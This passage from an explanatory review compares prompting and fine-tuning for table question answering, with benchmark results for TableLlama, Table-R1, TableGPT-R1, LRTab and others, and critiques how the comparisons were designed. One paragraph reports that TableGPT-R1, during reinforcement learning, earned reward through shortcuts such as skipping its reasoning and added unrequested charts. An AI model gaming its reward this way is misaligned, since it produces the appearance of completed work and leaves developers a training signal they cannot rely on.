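With 500 items, GPT-4's scores have a margin of error of about four points. TableLlama's leads over GPT-4 are well outside that margin on HiTab and TabFact but not on FEVEROUS and WikiSQL. On two other out-of-domain sets, TableLlama did better than GPT-4 at describing table cells in a sentence (20.8 BLEU against 12.2) and worse at answering in a dialogue about a table.

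TableLlama's widest lead was on labelling columns by type, where it scored 94.4 and GPT-4 scored 31.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The hundreds of labels come from Freebase, an old database of facts, and many are long and oddly specific. Examples of how annotators applied such a scheme help a model much more than general intelligence does.

On WikiTableQuestions, by contrast, TableLlama gained less than six points and scored about half as much as GPT-4, even though it had trained on two kinds of question answering with Wikipedia tables among the sources. TAPEX, a smaller and older model, scored more than 20 points higher than TableLlama because it had trained on this benchmark's own questions.

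Zhang and colleagues also trained separate models on one dataset each. The model trained only on TabFact scored 74.9% there and 56.2% on FEVEROUS. The FEVEROUS score was well above the starting model's 29.7%, so some of the training had carried over. But the model scored zero on the other 12 test sets, even where the starting model had scored 20 or 30%, presumably because it had learned to answer every request with a verdict. Training on all eight tasks prevented this and raised the FEVEROUS score to 73.8%.

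### What a model can lose

Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning*, compared TableLlama and two later specialists with the models they were fine-tuned from. On a collection of synthetic table tasks that none of the three specialists had trained on, all three did worse than the original models. TableLLM had the largest drop, from 33.4% to 18.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell by 9 to 14 points.

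Two of the three also became worse at following instructions. In one test, when prompted for a list of famous mothers in JSON, TableLlama answered with "Mommy" and "Dad", and TableLLM wrote Python code.

Deng and Mihalcea attribute much of the damage to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. All three developers had used 2 × 10⁻⁵. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a rate 20 to 40 times smaller worked best, improving the model's performance on tables and leaving its general abilities mostly intact.

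They also found that most of the improvement came from the first 200 or so examples of a dataset, so they trained a model called TAMA on 200 examples from each of 13 datasets, 2,600 in all. Its HiTab accuracy rose from 32.8% to 63.5%. This was close to TableLlama's score and used a thousandth as many examples, although TAMA started from a much better model. On the synthetic tasks, which were again out-of-domain, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 64.9%, while GPT-4 scored 80.2%. TAMA's instruction-following score fell by five points.

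TAMA changes the cost comparison, because the 200 TabFact claims it trained on would cost at most $30 at the rates Chen and colleagues paid. But it got only 73.8% on TabFact, while models that train on all the claims usually get well over 80%.

Three of those models come from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned three starting models, each with about seven billion weights, separately on four published training collections. One collection was a reduced version of TableLlama's, with 107,000 examples from TabFact, HiTab and FeTaQA. The results below show how training on it changed accuracy on TabFact and on InfoTabs, another fact-verification benchmark that was not in the training data.

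| Starting model | TabFact before | TabFact after | InfoTabs before | InfoTabs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.3 | 86.8 | 42.8 | 27.7 |
| OLMo | 38.2 | 83.8 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Phi-3 | 65.3 | 86.2 | 62.3 | 54.3 |

Training narrowed the gap between the three models on TabFact from 27 points to at most three, but all three got worse on InfoTabs. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned patterns specific to TabFact rather than how to check a claim.

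Some of the fall may simply be due to a change in table format. The tables in the training data had vertical bars between cells, while those in the InfoTabs test were in HTML, the code of web pages. On WikiTableQuestions, the tuned Mistral got 47.4% in a test that followed TableLlama's set-up, but only 23.8% in the later test with HTML tables. OLMo fell from 38.8% to 6.7%, while Phi-3 hardly changed. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a specialist that loses half its accuracy when the set-up changes has not learned to read tables in general.

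The effect of training on general abilities also depended on the starting model. Mistral lost 21 to 29 points on instruction following with every training collection, even at a very low learning rate. OLMo moved by at most about three points in either direction, and Phi-3 improved with all four collections. MMLU scores changed by less than two points in every case.

In the published version, *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same team worked out how much of the variation in the models' scores on unfamiliar table tasks came from the starting model and how much from the training data. They used a Shapley decomposition, which splits the credit between two factors that act together. If *R*²(*B*) is the share of the variation that the starting model explains by itself, *R*²(*D*) the share that the training data explains by itself, and *R*²(*B*, *D*)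 the share that both explain together, the starting model's credit is

½ [*R*²(*B*) + *R*²(*B*, *D*) − *R*²(*D*)].

The starting model's credit is the average of what it explains alone and what it adds once the training data is already in the calculation. It came to 81.6%, and the training data's credit came to 13.8%. The comparison included only three models, of which OLMo was much the weakest, so a different choice of models could change these figures considerably. But they fit the individual scores. For Phi-3, the best training collection without HiTab examples raised HiTab accuracy from 39.6% to 45.3%, and the collection with HiTab examples raised it to 63.6%.

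TableLLM's training collection helped most with unfamiliar questions. It improved all three models on HiTab by six to nine points, although it contained no HiTab questions. Its developers had used GPT-3.5 to add a line of reasoning to many of the answers, so that models would be trained on how to get the number as well as on the number itself. Deng and colleagues think this added reasoning is why the training helped with unfamiliar questions.

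### Training the reasoning

Yang and colleagues went much further in this direction with the Table-R1 models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on 48,563 items: 13,706 from WikiTableQuestions, 6,793 from HiTab, 20,740 from TabFact and 7,324 from FeTaQA.

One was distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long chain of thought and an answer for every item. Yang and colleagues threw out the items it got wrong and fine-tuned the small models on the remaining 33,601 chains.

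The other was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which needs no reasoning chains written in advance. The small model makes 16 attempts at each item, and a program scores them. For short answers and verdicts, an attempt scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For FeTaQA, the reward is the average of BLEU and a similar score called ROUGE-L. The model also gets a small reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

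Training then makes the better attempts more probable. Each attempt gets an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

where *R*ᵢ is its reward. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at the motocross question end in 7, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the others. It also stops rewarding a change once a token has become 28% more probable or 20% less probable than it was when the model wrote the attempts, which prevents a few lucky ones from pulling the model too far. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that item.

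WikiTableQuestions, HiTab and TabFact are in-domain here. FEVEROUS and FinQA, which has questions about company reports that require arithmetic, are out-of-domain.

| Model | WikiTableQuestions | HiTab | TabFact | FEVEROUS | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 52.3 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| – distilled | 83.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| – reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
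| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 54.8 | 61.8 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 66.4 |
| – distilled | 81.9 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| – reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 74.0 |

On WikiTableQuestions, training raised both small models' scores by 25 to 32 points. All four trained versions beat GPT-4.1 by more than ten points, and the distilled ones also beat DeepSeek-R1, which generated their training data. A distilled model can outperform the model that generated its data because it trains only on reasoning chains whose final answers match the benchmark's.

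However, the trained small models did not beat every general-purpose model, even in-domain. QwQ-32B led on WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4.1 on HiTab and DeepSeek-V3 on TabFact. Table-R1 was ahead of these models only on FeTaQA, which is scored with BLEU. For short answers and verdicts, a model with seven or eight billion weights can therefore come within three points of the best general-purpose model in the comparison. This is a strong argument for using the small models to reduce cost, although they are still less accurate.

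### How far the gains carry over

Outside the training benchmarks, the general-purpose models were better on FEVEROUS and FinQA. GPT-4.1 scored 87.7% on FEVEROUS, compared with 80.2% for the best of the four trained models. Training had added less than two points to each of the four models' FEVEROUS scores. On FinQA, the best trained model scored 71.7%, GPT-4.1 74.0% and DeepSeek-V3 78.6%.

The specialists did better on other benchmarks. On PubHealthTab, a set of public-health claims, the Llama model with reinforcement learning had the highest score, 91.6%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 85.0% to over 96% on TabMWP, which has school mathematics problems with tables. Across the six out-of-domain benchmarks with accuracy scores, it gained just under eight points on average with either kind of training. On the three in-domain ones, it gained 19 points with reinforcement learning and 20 with distillation.

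Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than distillation. Their accuracy scores don't really support this, since Qwen2.5-7B gained the same amount from both methods and Llama gained more from distillation. Reinforcement learning did better on tasks that ask for longer text, but those tasks are scored by overlap with a reference, which part of the training reward also measured.

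The clearest evidence that the benefit is mostly in-domain comes from comparing Yang and colleagues' distilled Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek's own distilled model of seven billion weights, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in general and not from its work on these tables. Yang and colleagues' model was 22 points better on average on WikiTableQuestions, HiTab and TabFact. On the six out-of-domain benchmarks it was less than three points better on average, and on two of them, including FEVEROUS, it was slightly worse. The two models may have had different starting points, but they had the same teacher and similar sizes. Outside the benchmarks that supplied the training tables, general practice in reasoning seems to have been nearly as useful as practice on tables.

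Still, this kind of training carries over much better than TableLlama's did. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on short-answer questions only. Although it saw no TabFact claims in training, its TabFact accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.2%, little more than a point below the version that also trained on TabFact. It also reached 82.7% on FEVEROUS, more than any other Table-R1 model. TableLlama's single-task models had often scored zero on unfamiliar tasks. They had learned to produce a certain kind of answer, whereas this model had practised finding rows and comparing numbers, which checking a claim also requires. However, training made the model worse at FeTaQA, which asks for sentence-long answers.

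Another experiment bears on whether training adds a skill or only makes the model use one more reliably. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts per question on WikiTableQuestions and HiTab and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If Qwen2.5-7B could already solve the problems but often slipped, many attempts should let it catch up with its trained version. The trained models stayed ahead throughout. Some of their lead could be due to the untrained model giving answers in the wrong form, which more attempts would not necessarily fix, but the result suggests that training did more than improve reliability.

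### Specialists that learn from general-purpose models

The distilled Table-R1 models are hard to count as evidence for either side. They are clearly specialists, since they trained on the benchmark's own questions. But a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the reasoning they learned from, and the human labels served mainly to filter out its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got about 69% of the training items right by Yang and colleagues' checks, so anyone who could prompt it already had access to most of the knowledge needed to build the specialist.

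The versions trained with reinforcement learning had no such teacher and scored only two or three points lower on WikiTableQuestions, so distillation can't explain most of the gain. But it does give a company with a steady stream of table questions another option. Instead of sending each question to a large model, the company can use the large model once to prepare training material and then run a small one. The teacher's work then becomes part of the one-time cost *F* in the formula from the first section.

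*TableGPT-R1* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied on general-purpose models even for the labels. The team put their training questions to DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, and kept a question for reinforcement learning only if at least two of the three gave the same final answer. Their specialist starts from Qwen3-8B and runs Python code on the table, for as many rounds as needed, before it answers. In some training examples, it received only the file name and had to open the table itself.

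Reinforcement learning proved hard to control. In early runs, the reward rose quickly for 50 steps and then levelled off. Between steps 120 and 200, the model's general abilities dropped sharply, and it began to earn rewards through shortcuts such as skipping the reasoning. It also learned to add unrequested charts. Yang, Huang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary charts, split the training into three stages, starting with general reasoning problems, and stopped each stage at step 200.

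The finished model kept most of its general abilities. Compared with Qwen3-8B, it gained ten points on a mathematics competition and lost almost five on graduate-level science questions, with an average gain of one point over seven benchmarks. On table tasks the gains were very uneven:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | TableGPT-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing SQL (Spider) | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| Writing SQL (BIRD) | 61.7 | 63.2 |
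| Checking facts in complex tables | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| Numerical reasoning in complex tables | 39.4 | 49.0 |
| Data analysis with code (InfiAgent) | 56.8 | 80.5 |
| Drawing charts with code | 24.7 | 55.8 |

The largest gains were on tasks where the model had to run code and react to the result, which is what it was trained to do. Qwen3-8B already wrote SQL well, and training barely improved its SQL.

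Yang, Huang and colleagues also tested the Qwen version of Table-R1 trained with reinforcement learning, which did badly and scored zero on the fact-checking and numerical questions in the table above. That score can hardly reflect its ability, since it did well on other fact-checking and arithmetic benchmarks in its developers' own tests. More likely, it gave its answers in the format it had learned in training, and the scoring program could not read them. A user whose program had to read the answers would have had the same problem.

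Yang, Huang and colleagues report 14 scores on table tasks for both the specialist and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from the same family with four times as many weights. Each model is ahead on seven. The specialist won by wide margins on charts and data analysis, and the larger model was mostly ahead on questions it could answer by reading the table.

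## The case that most comparisons confuse the method with the model

Many of the results so far compare whole systems. In 2022, GPT-3 with one demonstration and a chain of thought scored 44.2% on WikiTableQuestions, while the fine-tuned TAPAS scored 48.8%. The 4.6-point gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the two systems differ in almost everything else as well.

| | GPT-3, prompted | TAPAS, fine-tuned |
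|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | Under one billion |
| Pre-training | Mostly web pages and code | General text, then 6.2 million Wikipedia tables |
| Training to follow instructions | Yes | No |
| Labelled table questions | One | Thousands, including the training set of WikiTableQuestions |
| Written reasoning | Yes | No |

A benchmark score measures the whole system, which includes the base model, its prior training, the labelled examples and the method of adapting it. If two systems differ in several of these, you can't tell from their scores which difference mattered. Prompting might be a weak method that scores well because the model is huge, or fine-tuning might be a weak method that scores well because it uses thousands of labels. The scores of GPT-3 and TAPAS are consistent with both explanations.

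Comparisons between specialists have the same problem. Deng and colleagues point out that developers of table models started from different base models, such as Llama and GPT-3.5, and that each introduced new training data. Deng and colleagues therefore retrained the same three models on every collection of training data.

A matched comparison applies prompting and fine-tuning to the same base model with the same labelled examples. It can show what changing the weights adds for that model and that amount of data. A system comparison sets the best available prompted system against the best tuned one, whatever their size or data, and can show which is more accurate today. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about the methods from a system comparison.

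### The same model, adapted in two ways

How much this matters depends on how much the model affects the results. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, measured this effect on text classification. They used OPT, a family of Meta models trained on the same text, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights. In the main experiments, they gave each method 16 labelled examples and repeated the runs with ten different samples of examples.

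Two of their datasets, RTE and MNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The prompted model received the 16 solved examples followed by a new pair. The fine-tuned model went through the 16 examples 40 times in training before it was tested. Both answered with whichever of "Yes" and "No" they gave the higher probability, without writing out any reasoning.

The out-of-domain test used part of HANS, a dataset with pairs like "The clerk phoned the judge" and "The judge phoned the clerk". The sentences share all their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A model that has learned to output "Yes" whenever the words overlap will do no better than guessing on HANS.

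Suppose someone had compared the largest prompted model with the smallest fine-tuned one, after both had used examples from RTE. Prompting would have won on HANS by 11 points. Writing *S* for the score, this gap splits into two parts:

*S*(prompted, 30B) − *S*(tuned, 125M) = [*S*(prompted, 30B) − *S*(tuned, 30B)] + [*S*(tuned, 30B) − *S*(tuned, 125M)].

The first bracketed term compares the methods at the same model size and accounts for only two points of the gap. The other nine points come from changing the size of the tuned model. The gap can also be split using the small prompted model, which scored the same as the small tuned one. In that split, size accounts for the whole gap.

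At some model sizes, fine-tuning was far more accurate than prompting. The table below gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points, for the three largest sizes. Mosbach and colleagues chose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning, and each column uses a different method of choosing.

| Weights | RTE, best checkpoint in-domain | RTE, best checkpoint on HANS | MNLI, best checkpoint in-domain | MNLI, best checkpoint on HANS |
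|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

With in-domain selection, fine-tuning's large lead disappears at 30 billion parameters. On RTE, prompting improved by about eight points between 13 and 30 billion parameters, while fine-tuning got about five points worse. A matched comparison would therefore have shown fine-tuning clearly ahead at 13 billion but tied with prompting at 30 billion.

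In-domain, the two methods were within a point of each other on RTE at these three sizes. On MNLI, prompting led by one, three and six points, from the smallest model to the largest. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion weights both in-domain and out-of-domain. Their results support the out-of-domain claim only if the checkpoint is chosen by its score on HANS, and their MNLI results contradict the in-domain claim.

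### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

At 30 billion weights, fine-tuning ties with prompting, but it leads by six or ten points when checkpoints are selected on HANS. But the MNLI checkpoints that beat prompting by ten points on HANS scored ten points below it on MNLI itself. A checkpoint that has stopped relying on shared words may do worse on ordinary pairs, where shared words are often a good clue.

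This kind of selection also uses labels. Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints with the full evaluation set, which they admit is unrealistic, since anyone with that many labelled examples would do better to train on them. To see how many were needed, they tested smaller sets. For a model with 13 billion weights, accuracy on 50 out-of-domain examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set during training. But 50 is still three times the number of training examples, and the prompted models in the table used one fixed wording, with no such selection.

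The results also varied greatly with the choice of the 16 examples. The largest prompted model averaged 56.7% on HANS with examples from MNLI, but its best run reached 72.3%. On a third dataset, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, most models did worse than always giving the more common answer. The averages for RTE and MNLI are more informative. The Pythia models, a second family, gave broadly similar results on RTE, where fine-tuning with in-domain selection led by six points out-of-domain at the largest size, 12 billion weights.

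None of these tasks involved a table, and all of them needed only a "Yes" or "No", whereas the largest gains from prompting on WikiTableQuestions came from written reasoning. Sixteen examples are also very few for fine-tuning, which kept improving with 128 on the larger models, while even 32 examples from RTE did not fit in OPT's prompt. So the experiment doesn't show which method is better for tables, but it does show that a difference in model size can produce an 11-point gap between methods that perform about equally well on the same model.

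### A tuned model with a head start

An unmatched comparison can also favour fine-tuning. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared a tuned model of 11 billion weights with prompted GPT-3 on nine classification and multiple-choice datasets. Both had between 20 and 70 labelled examples per dataset. The tuned model got 72.4% right, while the largest GPT-3, which was 16 times as large, got 66.6%.

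Their method leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of multipliers that enlarge or shrink the numbers passed between parts of the network. Every multiplier starts at one, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The multipliers for a task take up 4.2 megabytes, and learning them took half an hour on one graphics card and cost about $2.

But the tuned model started from T0, which its developers had already fine-tuned on a large mixture of other labelled tasks. The other scores in the paper show how much this contributed:

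| Model | Use of the task's labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5, before the mixture of tasks | In the prompt | 49.6 |
| T0, after the mixture of tasks | None | 66.9 |
| T0 with learned multipliers | Fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | In the prompt | 66.6 |

T0 already matched GPT-3 before seeing any examples of the task. Fine-tuning on the task then added 5.5 points, almost all of its lead over GPT-3. This is a real gain on a fixed model, but the experiment has no fair prompting result to compare it with, because T0's developers had trained it to answer without demonstrations and it got worse when given them. The multipliers also had an advantage, since Liu, Tam and colleagues first trained them on the mixture of tasks used to train T0.

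The case on compute is stronger. By their estimate, the tuned model needs about 1.1 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per answer, and GPT-3 with its demonstrations needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Training took 2.7 × 10¹⁶. With these figures, the formula from the first section, *F*/(*p* − *f*), shows that fine-tuning uses less compute in total after about 20 answers. If GPT-3 can process the demonstrations once and store the result, the break-even point is closer to 800. Neither figure includes the earlier training of T0 or the cost of labels, and much of the saving comes from using a smaller model.

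### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent matched experiments use invented material, so that neither method benefits from the model's earlier training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols built by fixed rules. They gave both methods the same strings, ranging in number from 1 to 1,024, and then tested whether a model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with a few symbols changed.

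Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language as the examples, although prompting came close in some models. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if that language resembled the one in the examples. Fine-tuning reached about the same level in every model, while prompting depended heavily on the model's size and family, and on which symbols the language used. Prompting results from a single model are therefore especially hard to generalise.

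Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison: a precisely defined task, equal resources and a measure that means the same thing for both methods. They find that earlier studies on both sides fall short. Some that favoured fine-tuning used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples for the two methods, and some that favoured prompting stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. They also object to Mosbach and colleagues' measure of success. Their objection is convincing for the probabilities that models assign to text, which depend on the prompt and the weights in ways that have little to do with skill. It is weaker for table questions, where a user mainly wants to know how many answers are right. Their own study gives both methods equal data but not equal computing power.

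Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got a very different result with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared fine-tuning the model on invented facts with putting those facts in its prompt. In one dataset, the model was told that a fictional person had directed a film, and then had to pick the director's name from several when given the film. It was almost always right with the facts in the prompt, but almost never right after ordinary fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence. Prompting also did better on logical deductions, though its advantage was smaller when the facts formed a large connected system.

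Lampinen and colleagues closed much of this gap by changing the training data. They put the facts in the model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat prompting. The distilled Table-R1 models follow the same pattern, since they are trained on reasoning that a model produced with the material in its prompt.

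The failure to reverse a fact probably matters less for tables, because a fine-tuned specialist has learned a skill rather than the contents of the test tables, and it still receives each table in its prompt. A closer parallel is a preliminary experiment in which Gemini had to learn a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting beat fine-tuning there too, especially with few examples. But all these results come from one model, and "prompting" often meant putting an entire training set in the prompt rather than one or two demonstrations.

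### Labels that never appear in the prompt

Equal data is harder to check than equal size, because a prompt shows only some of the labelled examples used to develop it. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked how much earlier results had depended on choosing the prompt using extra labelled examples. They tested nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on recalling facts such as a person's birthplace. For each kind of fact, they had five labelled examples and about 12 possible wordings of the prompt.

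Someone who really has only five examples can choose a prompt wording by cross-validation, which means putting four in the prompt, checking how well the model predicts the fifth, and repeating until each example has been held out once. Wordings chosen by this or a related method were only slightly better than a random choice, and five to seven points less accurate than the best wording according to a larger labelled set. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random.

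Perez and colleagues therefore distinguish "true" few-shot learning, which uses only the few examples provided, from "tuned" few-shot learning, which also uses a larger set to choose the prompt or settings. They argue that the second kind is not few-shot learning at all. Its fair rival is a model fine-tuned on the same total,

*N* = examples in the prompt + examples used to make choices.

Counting this way changes how several prompted table systems look.

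| System | Solved examples in each prompt | Labelled examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's GPT-3 prompts | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2, plus any used to refine the prompt |
| Optimised instructions | None | 100 |
| Retrieved demonstrations in *UnifiedSKG* | 5 | The whole training set |
| LRTab | At most 1, plus written advice | About 3,500 per benchmark |

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* describes all its experiments as zero-shot because the prompts contain no demonstrations, but the search for better instructions used 100 labelled claims, 20 of them from TabFact. The most reliable search method for chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy on TabFact's complex claims from 77.6% to 80.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 75.5% to 80.1% for Gemma3-12B. When the models could also query the table with SQL, the effects were larger and less predictable. One method raised Gemma3-12B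 from 64.9% to 79.8%, and another lowered Qwen3-8B from 83.8% to 75.5%.

The labels partly taught the model when to reject a claim. In one case, Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning and tended to accept claims too readily. After the search, it rejected 2,880 false claims, up from 1,648, but accepted only 2,941 true ones, down from 3,870. Its accuracy rose from 64.1% to 67.6%. Fine-tuning can also teach a model how often to say "false", so this gain is hard to count as evidence for prompting without training data. The natural comparison would be with the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the same 100 claims, but *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* does not include it.

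Retrieving demonstrations from a training set requires even more labels, because different test questions need different examples. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, complain that earlier work "hardly discussed" this requirement. They fixed the number of labels in advance and used a program to pick varied, typical examples for people to label. On six of ten datasets, 18 examples chosen this way worked better than 100 random ones.

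Su and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning at equal numbers of labels on three tasks, and prompting reached similar accuracy with a tenth to a hundredth of the labels. This comparison controls for the number of labels but not for the model, because prompting and fine-tuning used different models. Before-and-after tests such as Table-R1's have the opposite problem, since they keep the model fixed but give one side all the labels.

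LRTab goes furthest in using a training set without changing the weights of the model that answers. In *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding*, Gao, Chen and Sun (2025) had a model attempt about 3,000 training questions per benchmark. After a wrong answer, the model was given the correct one and wrote a piece of advice, such as not to process dates with Python if the table writes them in several formats. It then tried the question again with the advice, which the system stored only if the new answer was right. For a test question, the system retrieves advice from similar tables, ranks it with a small language model fine-tuned on 500 more labelled questions, and adds the most promising pieces to the prompt.

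With GPT-4o, LRTab scored 80.0% on WikiTableQuestions. The best fine-tuned system in the comparison, based on the much smaller BART-Large, scored 69.1%. But on a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4o scored 76.3% when it could run Python code but had nothing from the training set. LRTab's stored advice raised this to 78.0%, so most of the 11-point lead comes from the model and the code. On TabFact, the advice raised the score from 92.2% to 93.3%.

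With samples of 500, gains of one or two points are uncertain, but they appeared for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks. Randomly chosen advice made almost no difference, so the gain does not come just from a longer prompt. Adding more material from the training set could even hurt. GPT-4o mini fell from 87.0% to 78.3% on TabFact when its prompt contained both advice and a solved example.

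By the definition used here, prompting with one solved example is still few-shot prompting, wherever the example came from. But calling the whole system few-shot is misleading once its accuracy depends on labels that aren't reflected in the number of examples in the prompt. This is clearly true of LRTab, which has a training phase, a validation phase and a fine-tuned component. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit new applications where labels are hard to get. The one-time work of running the models over the training, validation and test questions took about two weeks and an estimated $3,200 in OpenAI fees.

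### Why an unmatched comparison can still be right

Someone who has to answer questions about tables is choosing between systems and has no reason to handicap one of them. If GPT-4o with LRTab gets 80% and a fine-tuned BART-Large gets 69%, they can decide whether the extra 11 points are worth the higher price per question. Whether those points come from the method or the model doesn't affect that decision.

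Insisting on the same base model can also be unfair. Fine-tuning works well on small models, while prompting in 2022 needed very large ones, so a matched test on a small model of that period would have compared fine-tuning with a method that nobody would have used at that size. Using a very large model for both methods is also unrealistic for many users, who can't afford to tune one. With closed models, a matched test may not be possible. Mosbach and colleagues left out GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't explain what its fine-tuning service did to the model.

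This is a good defence of system comparisons, as long as they draw conclusions only about systems. Fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on WikiTableQuestions in Chen's 2022 list, but the order was reversed in Liu, Wang and Chen's list a year later. Many of the newer prompted systems used a different model or ran code, so the reversal is weak evidence about whether changing the weights helps. A company that took the 2022 result to mean that fine-tuning is better in general might have paid for thousands of labels it did not need.

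Comparing methods on the same model can mislead a buyer in the opposite way. Table-R1's training made small models far more accurate on WikiTableQuestions, but the general-purpose QwQ-32B scored higher without that training.

No table study described so far both prompts and fine-tunes the same model using the same labels. Such a test could compare a system like LRTab, which uses the labels through prompting, with the same open model fine-tuned on the same 3,500 questions. Until someone runs it, the size of the advantage from fine-tuning on table tasks remains uncertain, even where one system is obviously better.

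## How the choice of test data and rival systems shifts the result

Even in a matched comparison, the evaluator has to choose how much of each table to give the model, which items to test, which other systems to list, and whether to trust the stored answers. Each choice can move a score by several points, and the gap between prompting and fine-tuning is often no larger than that.

### Tables cut to fit the prompt

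Chen cuts tables to 22 rows, eight columns and ten words per cell, which can make a question impossible to answer. Suppose the motocross table had 30 riders, and a Belgian in 25th place had won one round. The model would receive only the first 22 rows and count seven Belgian wins instead of eight. Its answer would be marked wrong even though it had reasoned correctly from the rows it received.

Cutting the table affects some questions more than others. The model can still tell who won the series, because the winner is in the first row. Questions about totals, counts, averages or the last row are at risk in any long table, and a question about the ninth column becomes impossible to answer however short the table is. Guessing recovers some of the loss on TabFact but almost none on WikiTableQuestions.

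If a share *u* of the questions lose the cells they need, and the model gets none of those right, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *u*) × accuracy on the remaining questions.

Chen does not report *u*, the share of questions that became unanswerable when rows were cut from the tables. If it were 10%, Codex's 48.8% accuracy on WikiTableQuestions would correspond to 54.2% on the questions it could have answered. Chen names tables with 30 or more rows as the main source of errors, and the prompts for those tables lacked at least eight rows, so some errors that look like weak reasoning must come from missing data. But accuracy also fell steadily among shorter tables, where the cut would have removed much less, so GPT-3 had trouble with length as well.

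### What longer tables show

Newer models can take in much longer tables. *When TableQA Meets Noise* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds two test sets with large tables from Spider, a collection of databases and questions. STQA-L uses tables that were already large, and STQA-N uses tables enlarged with irrelevant data. The paper compares direct answers with EnoTab, a prompted system that splits the question into separate conditions, checks that each one matches something in the table, and then filters the table step by step. In one of the paper's examples, only three of 260 rows are relevant.

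The table below gives their results for GPT-4o mini. The lengths are averages over 200 tables from each set.

| Test set | Tokens per table | Direct answer | EnoTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | 343 | 73.5 | 89.2 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 627 | 52.6 | 74.6 |
| STQA-L | 8,967 | 59.8 | 72.5 |
| STQA-N | 26,742 | 57.6 | 78.2 |

The larger GPT-4o also improved with EnoTab, from 66.4% to 75.3% on STQA-L and from 62.8% to 80.3% on STQA-N. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak direct answers to irrelevant data in large tables and complex questions. Their scores only partly support table size as a cause. GPT-4o mini did worse on the short tables of WikiTableQuestions than on either set of large tables, and EnoTab helped it most on WikiTableQuestions. Question difficulty seems to matter at least as much as table length.

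Judging by table length, the standard benchmarks cover little of the problem. The average table in STQA-N is about 40 times as long as the average one in WikiTableQuestions. This could matter especially for specialists. Yang and colleagues capped prompts at 4,096 tokens when they trained Table-R1 with reinforcement learning, so most large tables would be longer than anything in that training. A high score on WikiTableQuestions is weak evidence of how well either kind of system would handle a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

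### Which items count

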